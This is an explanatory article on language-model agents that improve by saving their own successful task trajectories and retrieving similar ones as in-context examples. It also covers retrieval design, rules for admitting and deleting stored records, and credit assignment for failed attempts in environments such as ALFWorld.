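# Language-model agents that improve by reusing their own successful trajectories as in-context examples

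## How an agent can learn without changing its model

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over several steps, such as finding an object in a simulated house or getting an answer out of a database. Most agents keep nothing from one task to the next, so they treat every task as if it were their first (Sarukkai and Zhang, *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*). One remedy is to save the record of each task the agent solves and, when a new task arrives, add the most similar records to the model's prompt as worked examples. This can raise the success rate without changing the model. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) reports that this method raised one agent's success rate on simulated household tasks from 73% to 89%.

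*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier system of the same family, opens with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. An agent can meet this definition without changing its model, because the definition doesn't specify whether the improvement must be stored in the model or in a database next to it.

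### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a program around it, called the harness. The harness sends the model a text (the prompt), picks out the action in the model's answer, carries it out and sends back the result.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that later work builds on. At step t, the agent chooses its next action from a context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which holds every observation and action so far. *ReAct* added the option for the model to write a thought in plain language. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it joins the context and so influences what the model does next.

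In one run, the agent is in a kitchen with 25 places that can hold objects, and its goal is "put a clean knife in countertop". Its first thought splits the goal into finding a knife, washing it and putting it down, and its second lists likely places to look. The agent checks six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop before finding a knife on the second countertop. It then takes the knife to the sink, cleans it and leaves it on the first countertop. The run takes 16 actions and five thoughts. On the same task, an agent without thoughts tried to clean the knife before going to the sink, and never recovered.

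Researchers call this a sequential decision task. Each action affects what the agent can see and do next, and the agent sees only part of the situation at any moment. For example, a closed drawer hides its contents. In the version that Sarukkai and colleagues study, the success signal comes only at the end. It is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 if it has not or has run out of steps. In the knife run, this single digit gives little information about the agent's 16 actions. The agent passed six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them. It would have failed with that habit if the knife had been in a drawer, but the run still counts as a full success.

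A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt. Sarukkai and colleagues write it as τ = (g, p, {(o_t, r_t, a_t)}, s), where g is the goal, p is the plan, o_t, r_t and a_t are the observation, reasoning and action at step t, and s is the outcome. A store is a database of trajectories.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Yao and colleagues got their household results without training the model. They put two human-written trajectories into the prompt of PaLM-540B, and the model continued in the same manner. This is called in-context learning, and each trajectory in the prompt is an in-context example.

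The choice of examples strongly affected the agent's success. The team had three written trajectories for each type of household task and tried all six ordered pairs. With the same tasks and model, success ranged from 48% with the worst pair to 71% with the best. An older agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type reached 37%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) puts a harsher reading on results of this kind. Its experiments attribute the success to the close resemblance between the examples and the task at hand. Interleaving thoughts with actions did not explain it, and trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could upset the method. As an objection to the idea that ReAct makes models better planners, this is serious. For anyone who wants to build a store it is closer to encouragement, because a large store offers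 a better chance of a close match. The results of Zhao and colleagues point the same way. Their plain ReAct agent solved 40% of household tasks. With examples drawn at random from its own past successes, their system solved 42.5%, and with the most similar ones 59%. (The system also keeps written rules; similar examples without the rules gave about 55%.)

The harness finds similar examples with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness embeds the stored goals in advance, embeds the new goal when it arrives, and retrieves the k stored items that score highest. The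 knife run should score high for a request to put a clean lettuce on the dining table and lower for a request to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp.

The other way to use past successes is to fine-tune the model on them, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving the weights alone: fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, it can damage abilities the model already has, and the owners of the strongest models did not release the weights. Unreleased weights do not always prevent fine-tuning, though, since Sarukkai and colleagues later fine-tuned one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's paid service. With a store of trajectories, people can also read, correct or delete individual examples, and a different backbone can use the same store. The main drawback of a store is that the prompt's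 length is limited, and examples that are not retrieved have no effect on the agent.

### Three test environments

Most of the numbers for this method come from three simulated environments. One of them, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), turns household tasks from a visual simulator into text games. Its six types of task are placing an object, placing two, examining one under a light, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before placing it. The agent types short commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which also uses the environment, lists ten of them, including "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". The 134 standard test tasks all take place in rooms that do not occur in the training tasks, but they belong to the same six types.

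Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built InterCode-SQL as one of the coding environments in *InterCode*. The agent must answer a question in English from a database whose tables it does not know. It runs queries, reads the results or error messages, and chooses when to submit. The score multiplies the overlap between the agent's records and the correct ones by a factor for their order, so only the exact records in the right order earn a 1. Sarukkai and colleagues split the 1,034 questions at random. Since the questions cover only 20 databases, most test questions must concern a database that the agent has explored during training.

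In *WordCraft*, Jiang, Luketina and colleagues (2020) adapted the puzzle game Little Alchemy 2 to make Wordcraft. The player combines items to make new ones. For example, water and earth make mud, and moon and butterfly make moth. The game has about 700 items and 3,417 valid combinations. In each task, the player gets a goal item and a few starting items, some of them useless. Sarukkai and colleagues used tasks that need at most two combinations, and they chose different goal items for the training and test tasks.

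Their settings for the three environments were as follows.

| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks | Steps allowed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3,500 | 134 | 30 | Every condition in the goal holds |
| InterCode-SQL | 800 | 234 | 10 | The submitted query returns the correct records |
| Wordcraft | 4,000 | 500 | 4 | The agent has made the goal item |

The test tasks are held out, so they play no part in building the store. Sarukkai and colleagues left out WebShop, a simulated online shop popular in earlier work, because they found goals that no agent could achieve and tasks with wrong rewards. In the three environments they kept, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a program grades every attempt. Work outside a simulator often has neither predictable results nor automatic grading.

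### Retrying a task and learning for the next one

An agent can use experience to improve at the task it has just failed or at tasks it has never seen. Published success rates for these two kinds of improvement look alike but measure different things.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent retry tasks it has failed. After a failed attempt, the model reads its own trajectory, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and starts the same task again with the reflection in its prompt. The agent keeps at most the last three reflections. It solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks within twelve rounds, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. However, this count includes tasks solved only after repeated attempts, and part of what the agent learned was specific to the room. Shinn and colleagues note that the memory helps when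 there are too many surfaces to search in one attempt, since the agent can work through the room over several trials. Knowing which drawers are empty in one kitchen doesn't help in another. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the technique, combining it with a ReAct agent and again keeping at most three reflections.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that carries knowledge over to new tasks in the video game Minecraft. The agent proposes its own goals, writes a small program to reach each one, and revises the program until a second copy of GPT-4 judges that it has worked. It then stores the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description, and retrieves the five most relevant programs for each new goal. To test transfer, the team emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a fresh world and set four unfamiliar tasks.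 It solved all four in each of three runs. Without the library it solved nearly as many but usually needed more rounds of prompting, for instance 30 instead of 18 to make a golden sword. These figures are rough because each task had only three runs. It is more telling that the same library enabled a different agent, AutoGPT, to solve some tasks that it had failed every time on its own. Because the library holds code, the approach needs an environment that an agent can control by writing programs. It also relies on another model to judge whether each program has worked.

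ExpeL extended transfer between tasks to ordinary text trajectories. Its agent works through a set of training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries, and keeps the successes. It then gets one attempt at each new task, with a prompt that contains the most similar past successes along with rules that a model derived from the whole collection. In ALFWorld, this single attempt succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 54% for Reflexion after three retries. Adding three Reflexion retries raised ExpeL's success rate to 64%.

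Sarukkai and colleagues add a case between retrying and transfer. RAP (retrieval-augmented planning), a 2024 system by Kagaya and colleagues, makes several passes over one set of tasks, so its memory can already hold experience from the tasks it is later scored on. Such a score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new task.

### Choosing examples automatically

Separately, researchers studied which examples a prompt should contain. *DSPy* (2023) presents a framework for programming chains of language-model calls, including a tool that generates examples automatically. The tool runs the program on training inputs, checks each result against a metric, and keeps the traces that pass as demonstrations for later prompts. The idea of a model learning from its own verified output was therefore public two years before Sarukkai and colleagues published. But as they point out, such methods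 typically use one fixed set of examples for every input.

RAP and TRAD change the examples in the middle of a task. *TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues against retrieving whole trajectories by their goals, because two tasks with nearly the same wording can need quite different solutions, especially on unfamiliar websites, and because most of a long trajectory is irrelevant to the agent's next step. The TRAD agent instead writes a thought about its current situation and uses it to look up single steps from other trajectories. It also retrieves the steps before and after each match, labelled by order, in case the thought was slightly off. In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with fixed examples solved 90.6% of tasks, one with whole trajectories retrieved by goal solved 93.8%, and TRAD solved 96.8%. At an insurance company that used TRAD to automate office routines, the share of tasks completed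 rose from 65.0% to 92.5%.

In ExpeL, Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite. When they retrieved examples by the agent's latest reasoning instead of by the task, success in ALFWorld fell from 59% to 48.5%. They suspected that swapping examples mid-task made the agent less stable. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because ExpeL swapped entire trajectories while TRAD swaps short excerpts. Stepwise retrieval probably depends on keeping the excerpts short and in context. TRAD is not a self-improving system, because its examples come from experts and it never adds the agent's own successes to them.

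By early 2025, most of the parts existed, but in different systems. ExpeL stored its own successes but used the same examples throughout a task and mixed their effect with that of its rules. TRAD retrieved examples at each step but drew them from other people's work, and RAP relied on prompts written for each environment. Sarukkai and colleagues combined stepwise retrieval with a store that the agent fills with its own successes. They used the same plain prompts in every environment and started the store with 4 to 18 human-written trajectories, called seed examples. This let them ask how much an agent improves on held-out tasks from a growing store of successes alone, and which successes are worth keeping.

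## Building the loop: how trajectories are stored and retrieved

Sarukkai and colleagues call the basic version of their method Traj-Bootstrap. The agent works through a list of training tasks, and the harness stores the trajectory of each task the agent solves. Retrieval takes more design than storage because the store can grow to thousands of trajectories, while the prompt has room for only a few, and those should be relevant to the agent's next decision.

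### One task from start to finish

The agent uses the same underlying model to plan, reason and act. In Sarukkai and colleagues' pseudocode, an attempt at a goal g runs as follows.

1. The harness retrieves the trajectories whose goals are most similar to g.
2. With these as examples, the model writes a plan p.
3. The environment returns the first observation, o_1, and the harness retrieves new examples by g, p and o_1.
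4. The model reads the current observation, o_t, and writes its reasoning, r_t.
5. The harness retrieves again, this time by g, p and r_t.
6. With the new examples in the prompt, the model chooses an action, a_t, and the harness carries it out.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the environment ends the attempt or the agent runs out of steps.
8. If the attempt succeeded, the harness adds the trajectory to the store.

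A task with T actions therefore needs T + 2 retrievals and 2T + 1 calls to the model. The knife run described earlier has 16 actions, so it would need 18 retrievals and 33 calls.

The examples from step 5 stay in the prompt while the model writes its next thought, and the harness looks for better ones only after that. So if the agent opens a drawer and finds something unexpected, it first interprets the result using examples that matched its reason for opening the drawer.

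*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reuses most of this design in a system where a cheap model learns from an expensive model's trajectories. Its pseudocode produces both the reasoning and the action in one call per step, which saves almost half the calls. But the harness must then choose the examples before the model has written its new thought, so it retrieves them by the current observation instead.

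The harness stores trajectories in full, from the goal g to the outcome s, without summarizing them. It retrieves them mainly by the goal and plan, which describe the whole attempt, and by the reasoning, which describes a single step. The observations and actions are mostly for the model to read once the harness has found a match. Traj-Bootstrap keeps only successes, so the harness uses the outcome s to decide whether to store a trajectory.

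Sarukkai and colleagues state the aim as an optimization problem over stores. In simplified notation, they want

D* = arg max_D E[s(g, D)],

where s(g, D) is the outcome, 0 or 1, when the agent attempts goal g with store D, and E is the average over new tasks. The backbone, the prompts and the harness stay fixed, so the store is the only thing left to improve. Traj-Bootstrap doesn't search for the best store. It adds every success and relies on a larger store being a better one. The curated variants of the method choose among the successes.

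### Measuring similarity

Retrieval works on two levels. To write a plan, the agent needs examples of whole tasks that resemble the new one. To choose an action, it needs examples of moments that resemble the present moment, and these can come from tasks that differ in other ways. (An appendix to the paper names both the goal and the plan as keys for the level of whole tasks. When the agent first retrieves, though, it has no plan yet, and the pseudocode uses the goal alone.)

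The harness turns each goal, each plan and each piece of reasoning into a separate vector with MiniLM, a small embedding model. It searches the vectors with FAISS, a software library for finding the nearest vectors in a large collection. To score step j of a stored trajectory τ, it averages the cosine similarities of the keys:

score(τ, j) = [cos(g, g_τ) + cos(p, p_τ) + cos(r_t, r_τ,j)] / 3,

where each letter stands for the vector of that text. At the first step, the observation takes the place of the reasoning.

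The scheme is a simplified version of an earlier one, *RAP* (Kagaya, Thong and colleagues, 2024), which scores each stored trajectory by a weighted average of three similarities, for the task, the plan and a short search phrase. If the agent writes "I need to find the watch", for example, the phrase is "search watch". The harness compares the phrase with stored observations when the agent is looking for an object, and with stored actions when the agent is about to handle one. The weights also vary by environment, with more weight on the task where there are few kinds of task. The newer scheme uses equal weights and a single kind of step key, so nobody has to tune the retrieval for a new environment, but the harness can't give more weight to the key that is most informative there.

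In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested several retrieval designs with small open models and found that trajectories often tied for the same score when the task description was the only key. Ties are unsurprising in an environment like ALFWorld, where a few templates produce all the goals. Matching on the plan and the reasoning as well can break them.

The use of reasoning as a retrieval key comes from TRAD. Zhou and colleagues chose thoughts because they can include both history and future plans, and so carry more information about how one situation leads to the next. In ALFWorld, for example, a raw observation is mostly a list of objects, and the list for a countertop looks much the same whether the agent is still searching for a knife or has just washed one. A thought such as "I have the knife, and next I need to clean it" includes both what the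 agent has done and what it intends to do.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' web tasks, the agent had to search for good sources of potassium for toddlers. Retrieval by task description matched on the word "search" and returned irrelevant examples. Retrieval by thought returned steps in which an expert had opened the baby or children's section of an online shop, and the agent then correctly clicked on "Toddler". In another task, the agent had to type "New York" into a text box. Its thought was wrong, but the retrieved steps were still close enough to lead it to the right action. Zhou and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases don't show how often it helps.

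The expert trajectories in TRAD came without thoughts, so people wrote thoughts for a small sample and a language model, shown the expert's actions, wrote the rest. An agent's own trajectories don't need this work because the agent has already written a thought at every step. These thoughts should also be easier to match, since they come from the same model and prompt as the new thought used as the query.

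### A worked retrieval

This example uses invented similarity values. Suppose the store holds two trajectories. One is the knife run, whose goal was "put a clean knife in countertop", and for this example it has a thought at every step. In the other, the agent put a lettuce on a countertop without washing it. The new goal is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table, and the agent plans to find a lettuce, wash it and carry it to the table.

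| Stored trajectory | Similarity of goal | Similarity of plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean knife, to the countertop | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Lettuce, to the countertop | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Retrieval based only on the goal would rank the lettuce run first, because that run involves the same object. Taking the plan into account puts the knife run first, because it is the only one that includes washing.

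The agent has now picked up the lettuce and writes, "I have the lettuce. Next I need to wash it." The closest thought in the knife run has a similarity of 0.95 and is from step 13, where the agent has just taken the knife and goes to the sink. The closest thought in the lettuce run has a similarity of 0.70 and is from when the agent carries the lettuce to the countertop. Averaged over all three keys, the knife run scores (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.85 and the lettuce run scores (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.70.

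The harness picks the knife run and cuts out a window of five steps around step 13. In step 11 the agent goes to the second countertop and sees the knife, in step 12 it takes it, in step 13 it goes to the sink, in step 14 it cleans the knife, and in step 15 it goes to the first countertop. This gives the model a complete example of washing something, including the exact wording of the commands.

The window leaves out the ten earlier search steps, in which the agent walked past closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. Those steps are still in the store, however. When the agent is later reasoning about where to look for an object, the same procedure may well retrieve steps 1 to 5 of the knife run, and the model may copy that behavior.

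Traj-Bootstrap retrieves six or ten examples at a time, so a real agent with only two trajectories in its store would get excerpts from both. The ranking starts to matter when the store holds more close matches than the agent retrieves.

### How much to show, and how often to change it

Six five-step excerpts contain 30 steps of example text, compared with 96 for six whole trajectories as long as the knife run. Kagaya and colleagues also used excerpts to reduce noise from the rest of the trajectory, but much longer ones. In ALFWorld they showed either four excerpts with ten actions on each side of the best match or eight excerpts with five on each side, depending on the type of search phrase.

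Zhou and colleagues measured how window size affected performance on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. The agent got 24.5% of steps right with no neighboring steps, compared with 28.0% for the full system. Steps after the match helped more than steps before it, and the best setting was two steps after and none before. They attribute this to thoughts already containing the relevant history. Widening the window beyond a few steps in either direction brought no further gain. These results support a short window, but they suggest that the steps before the match in a window of five may be less useful. The test used GPT-3.5-turbo and expert trajectories, so the best setting could differ for another agent.

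In the same study, varying the number of examples from one to five made little difference. Ferraz and colleagues found that the number made a large difference for small models without fine-tuning, for which they retrieved whole trajectories written by a scripted expert. The table shows their success rates for one of these models, Ministral 3-8B, in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary-school science tasks. The harness retrieved trajectories either once, at the start of the task, or at every step.

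| Examples | ALFWorld, retrieved once | ALFWorld, every step | ScienceWorld, retrieved once | ScienceWorld, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 41.0% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 53.4% | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 63.8% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Each increase in the number of examples brought a large gain in ALFWorld, but in ScienceWorld the gains had nearly stopped by two examples. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that extra examples help when they add something new and relevant, and can hurt when they conflict or when the model can't make use of a longer prompt. Cost also grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

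If extra examples help only when they add something new, near-copies waste space in the prompt. The basic version of Traj-Bootstrap stores every success, so several of the six or ten examples could be almost the same. Sarukkai and Zhang describe a sister project in which an agent writes code for machine-learning libraries. That system avoids storing near-identical solutions and prioritizes those that were hard to find.

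The table gives little support for retrieving at every step, because the two methods stay within about two and a half points of each other. Constant refreshing lowered some models' scores substantially. With two examples, Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 82.8% to 73.1% in ALFWorld. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the model acts less coherently because its past actions remain in the prompt after the examples that led to them have gone. Refreshing is also slow, because a change near the start of the prompt forces the model to process everything after that point again, when it could normally reuse its earlier computations.

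These results fit the failure of mid-task retrieval in ExpeL, which also swapped whole trajectories. Traj-Bootstrap is probably more stable because it swaps short excerpts and because two of its three keys, the goal and the plan, stay the same throughout a task. The harness will therefore tend to return to the same trajectories and move the window along them. Ferraz and colleagues instead queried with the entire history so far, which changes with every step. Even so, their results are a reason to test retrieval at every step against the simpler alternative when building such an agent with a new backbone.

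The layout of the examples can matter even more. With four examples, Qwen 2.5-7B solved 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks when the harness wrote them as JSON chat records and 1.5% when it wrote them as plain text. For Ministral the gap was smaller, 64.2% against 48.5%, and with a single example plain text did slightly better. A store built with one backbone can be reused with another, but its contents may need a different layout.

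### One prompt for every environment

Sarukkai and colleagues use the same prompt templates in every environment and change only the examples. To keep the agent simple, they also leave out hierarchical methods, which divide a task among several levels of control. Apart from what the model learned in training, nearly all of the agent's information about an environment therefore has to come from the store. At the start, the store contains only the seed examples, so these have to show the model which commands exist, how to write them, and how to solve a task.

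*Inference-Time Distillation* gives an idea of how much examples can convey in this way. GPT-4.1-mini solved 18% of ALFWorld test tasks without examples. When Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues let it retrieve from 500 attempts by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 87%, close to the stronger model's own 89%. In AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate apps such as email and calendars, success rose from 28% to 55%. The store stayed fixed in these experiments, so the gain came from retrieval alone, not from a loop. Part of the gain must come from the model learning to write valid commands, which it could have learned from the first few examples.

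The agent is not completely generic, however, because it uses two small aids specific to particular environments, which Sarukkai and colleagues describe in an appendix. In ALFWorld, the harness also matches the category of the task, so that a cleaning task draws on other cleaning tasks. In the worked retrieval above, this would have favored the knife run from the start. In InterCode-SQL, the harness appends the query that solved a question to the goal of the stored trajectory, probably to keep the question and its answer together in the example, since a window of five steps can cut off the end of a run. Both aids depend on someone knowing the environment, either that its tasks fall into categories or that a single query captures the solution.

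They also drop the planning step in InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft. InterCode-SQL allows at most ten actions and Wordcraft four, so there is less to plan. Without a plan, the harness retrieves examples using only the goal and the current step.

### How solved tasks help to solve more

As the store grows, the agent becomes more likely to find an example close to its current situation. This raises its chance of success, and each success adds another trajectory. Sarukkai and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop. Suppose the agent usually fails at heating tasks because it tries to heat the object before going to the microwave. One lucky success adds a trajectory with the steps in the right order. The agent can retrieve that trajectory on the next heating task, and if it succeeds again, it has two such examples for the task after that.

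The loop depends on a first success at a similar type of task. Ferraz and colleagues tested Ministral on ALFWorld tasks that involve heating, cooling or placing two objects. With four examples per task from a store that covered all six task types, it solved 65.0% of these tasks. When the store contained only the other three types, it solved 7.1%. Retrieval can't make up for a missing type of experience, and an agent that never solves a certain type of task gains no examples of it, however often it tries. Seed examples matter because they can supply the first success for tasks that the agent would hardly ever solve unaided.

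Each attempt adds at most one trajectory, which also limits how fast the store can grow. Over the 3,500 training tasks in ALFWorld, an agent that solved 73% of tasks throughout would store 2,555 trajectories, while one that solved 89% would store 3,115, or about 22% more. If the feedback has a larger effect than this, it must come from which tasks the agent solves and how useful their trajectories are as examples.

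Sarukkai and colleagues compare the method to reward-weighted regression, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In reward-weighted regression, the program acts, and a training step then adjusts its parameters θ so that it becomes more likely to repeat its own actions, in proportion to the reward that followed them:

θ_new = arg max_θ Σ_i R_i log π_θ(a_i | c_i),

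where a_i is an action the program took, c_i is the context in which it took it, R_i is the reward, and π_θ(a_i | c_i) is the probability that the program with parameters θ assigns to the action. When the reward can only be 1 or 0, every term from a failed attempt disappears, and the program learns to imitate its successes. Traj-Bootstrap makes the same selection by storing only successes, but the imitation takes place in the prompt, and θ never changes.

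A weakness of both methods is that they give every action in a successful attempt the same weight, so an unnecessary step counts as much as the one that solved the task. A training step combines all successes into one set of parameters, which then affects everything the program does. A stored trajectory, by contrast, has no effect until the harness retrieves it, and then it can strongly influence that one decision.

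Sarukkai and colleagues note that one trajectory from early in training can influence many later ones by steering the agent toward a particular way of solving tasks. If the agent first solves a cleaning task by a roundabout route, it may follow the same route the next time, and each further success adds another example of that route to the store. Separate runs of the same method can therefore produce stores of different quality, and success rates did vary between runs in their experiments.

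## Deciding which attempts may enter the store

Apart from the seed examples, everything in the store comes from the agent's own attempts. Without a filter, these examples would on average be no better than what the agent already does, so imitating them would give it little chance to improve. Using the success signal to keep only the good attempts makes the stored examples better, on average, than the agent's attempts overall.

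How much a flawed signal matters depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent solves a share p of its tasks, and the signal accepts a share r of the real successes and a share f of the failures. The share of stored trajectories that are real successes is then

q = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an agent that solves 73% of its tasks gets a store that is 96% correct, while an agent that solves 17% gets one that is only 65% correct. Weak agents have the most to gain from good examples, but they also need the most accurate signal.

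### Four admission rules on three agents

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for adding records to a store. They used three agents, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone:

- The medical agent writes code to answer questions from electronic health records. It had 2,392 questions and retrieved four past records for each.
- The driving agent predicts a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 cases and retrieved one record for each. A prediction counts as a success if its average distance from the path in the dataset is below a fixed limit.
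- The network agent reads measurements of traffic from internet-connected devices and names the type of attack. It had 1,200 cases and retrieved three records for each.

Under one rule, the store never changes. Under another, the harness adds every attempt. Under a third, it adds only attempts that pass a language model's check, and under the fourth, only those that pass a check against the correct answer. This last check stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in parentheses.

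| Admission rule | Medical records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a model accepts | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Adding every attempt to the store was worse than adding none for the medical and driving agents. The choice of rule made little difference for the network agent, where the best rule beat the fixed store by three percentage points, or 37 of 1,200 cases. These rates average over the whole run, including early tasks when the store was still small, so they probably understate how much a well-filtered store helps by the end.

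The model's check for the medical agent was very crude, consisting only of the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. With this check the harness added 1,781 records, but the agent gave only about 750 correct answers in the whole run, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double that with the fixed store. The check does remove attempts that never reach an answer, and these may be especially bad examples.

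The driving agent used a separate prompt to have the model check whether a path led roughly toward the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. With this check, the agent did worse than with the fixed store. One likely reason is that the score measured how close a path was to the one in the dataset, and a path can be safe and roughly on course but still far from that one. The fixed store was also hard to beat because it contained correct paths from the dataset.

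### Why bad records spread

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. For the medical agent, they measured how similar two questions were by the cosine of their embeddings, and how similar two programs were with a tool for detecting copied code. As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches and their outputs became more similar to the stored ones. The pattern also appeared when the driving agent used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 as its underlying model.

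This correlation could arise without copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment with the driving agent. They let the agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately under every admission rule. In another test, they added random errors to the initial store, and performance fell within 500 cases even though the harness added no new records.

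Copying propagates errors, because an agent that retrieves a flawed record repeats the flaw and may store the result as a new record, which it can then copy in later tasks. When the harness added every attempt, or every attempt the model accepted, the agent fell steadily further behind the version with corrected records. When the harness checked attempts against the correct answer, the agent caught up, and after roughly 2,000 cases it did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

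A correct record can also be a poor example. Xiong and colleagues found records that closely matched new tasks but did not lead to similar outputs, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. Such a record takes up space in the prompt, but the agent still has to work out the answer largely by itself. A check at admission can't easily catch this, because the problem only shows when the agent uses the record.

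They therefore tested rules for deleting records:

- Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks.
- History-based deletion waits until the agent has retrieved a record several times, then removes it if the average result on those tasks is too low.
- Combined deletion uses both criteria.

With the correct answers as the standard, history-based deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for the medical agent, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network intrusion. Combined deletion gave the medical agent 42.9% with only 248 records, about a quarter as many as without deletion. When the model's judgement decided both what to add and what to delete, history-based deletion barely helped the medical agent and hurt the other two. The network agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable signal does harm twice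 here, first by admitting bad records and then by removing good ones. (Sarukkai and colleagues use a similar record of later results to score the usefulness of each trajectory.)

Deletion also matters because a correct record can become wrong after it enters the store. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on information from earlier ones. Agents succeeded 97–100% of the time when that information was still valid, but when it was out of date they succeeded only 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. More experience made the agents rely on it more, even when it no longer applied. ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft don't change over time, so results from them can't show this problem.

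### What failed attempts could teach

Traj-Bootstrap discards all failed attempts. In Wordcraft, where the agent solved 55% of test tasks with only the seed examples, that could mean discarding almost half of its early attempts. These come disproportionately from the hardest tasks, so the store has the fewest examples for the tasks where the agent needs more help.

Sarukkai and colleagues left failures out because of the credit assignment problem. To learn from a failed attempt, an agent has to distinguish the steps to imitate from those to avoid, but the success signal only shows that the attempt as a whole failed. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives the example of an ALFWorld agent that heats the right object and then puts it in the wrong place. Discarding this attempt loses a correct example of heating, while storing it could lead the agent to repeat the mistake.

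In a simulator, one can try to find the faulty step by replaying the game. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, returned ALFWorld games to a chosen turn, had the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives, and let it play on. The effect of the original action, a, is

A = p(a) − [p(b₁) + p(b₂) + p(b₃) + p(b₄)] / 4,

where p is the success rate after an action and b₁ to b₄ are the alternatives. Zhang measured this at 172 turns, with 16 continuations for each action, and then repeated the whole measurement, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two rounds agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.74) but less well on their ranking (0.33). In the second round, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Even 80 replays of a turn were usually too few to show whether the agent's action had mattered.

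Methods that need less computation did not clearly solve the problem. A model that scored the steps by reading the trajectory agreed only weakly with the replays (median correlation 0.11). Zhang also took 30 failed attempts, chose the turn where the agent had been least confident, and replaced its action with the best of the alternatives. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action, but by only 3.3 points compared with replacing an action at a random turn (uncertainty range −2.1 to 13.3). The experiment shows that a different action can turn some failures into successes, but not whether low confidence helps locate the mistake.

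*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports better results on a related problem, using a model that estimates the probability that each step made progress. In 72 failed ALFWorld attempts, only 21% of steps took the agent somewhere new, opened something or handled an object, but these made up 93% of the highest-scoring tenth of steps. A harness might use such scores to save the productive parts of a failed attempt. However, separating productive steps from idle ones is easier than finding a mistake. In the heating example, putting the object in the wrong place also counts as handling it.

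High scores on tests of finding mistakes can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators inserted an error at a known step and then let the agent continue. In 310 of 311 trajectories from one of its agents, the step with the inserted error was the last to contain written reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 99.7% of these trajectories, without reading any of the text.

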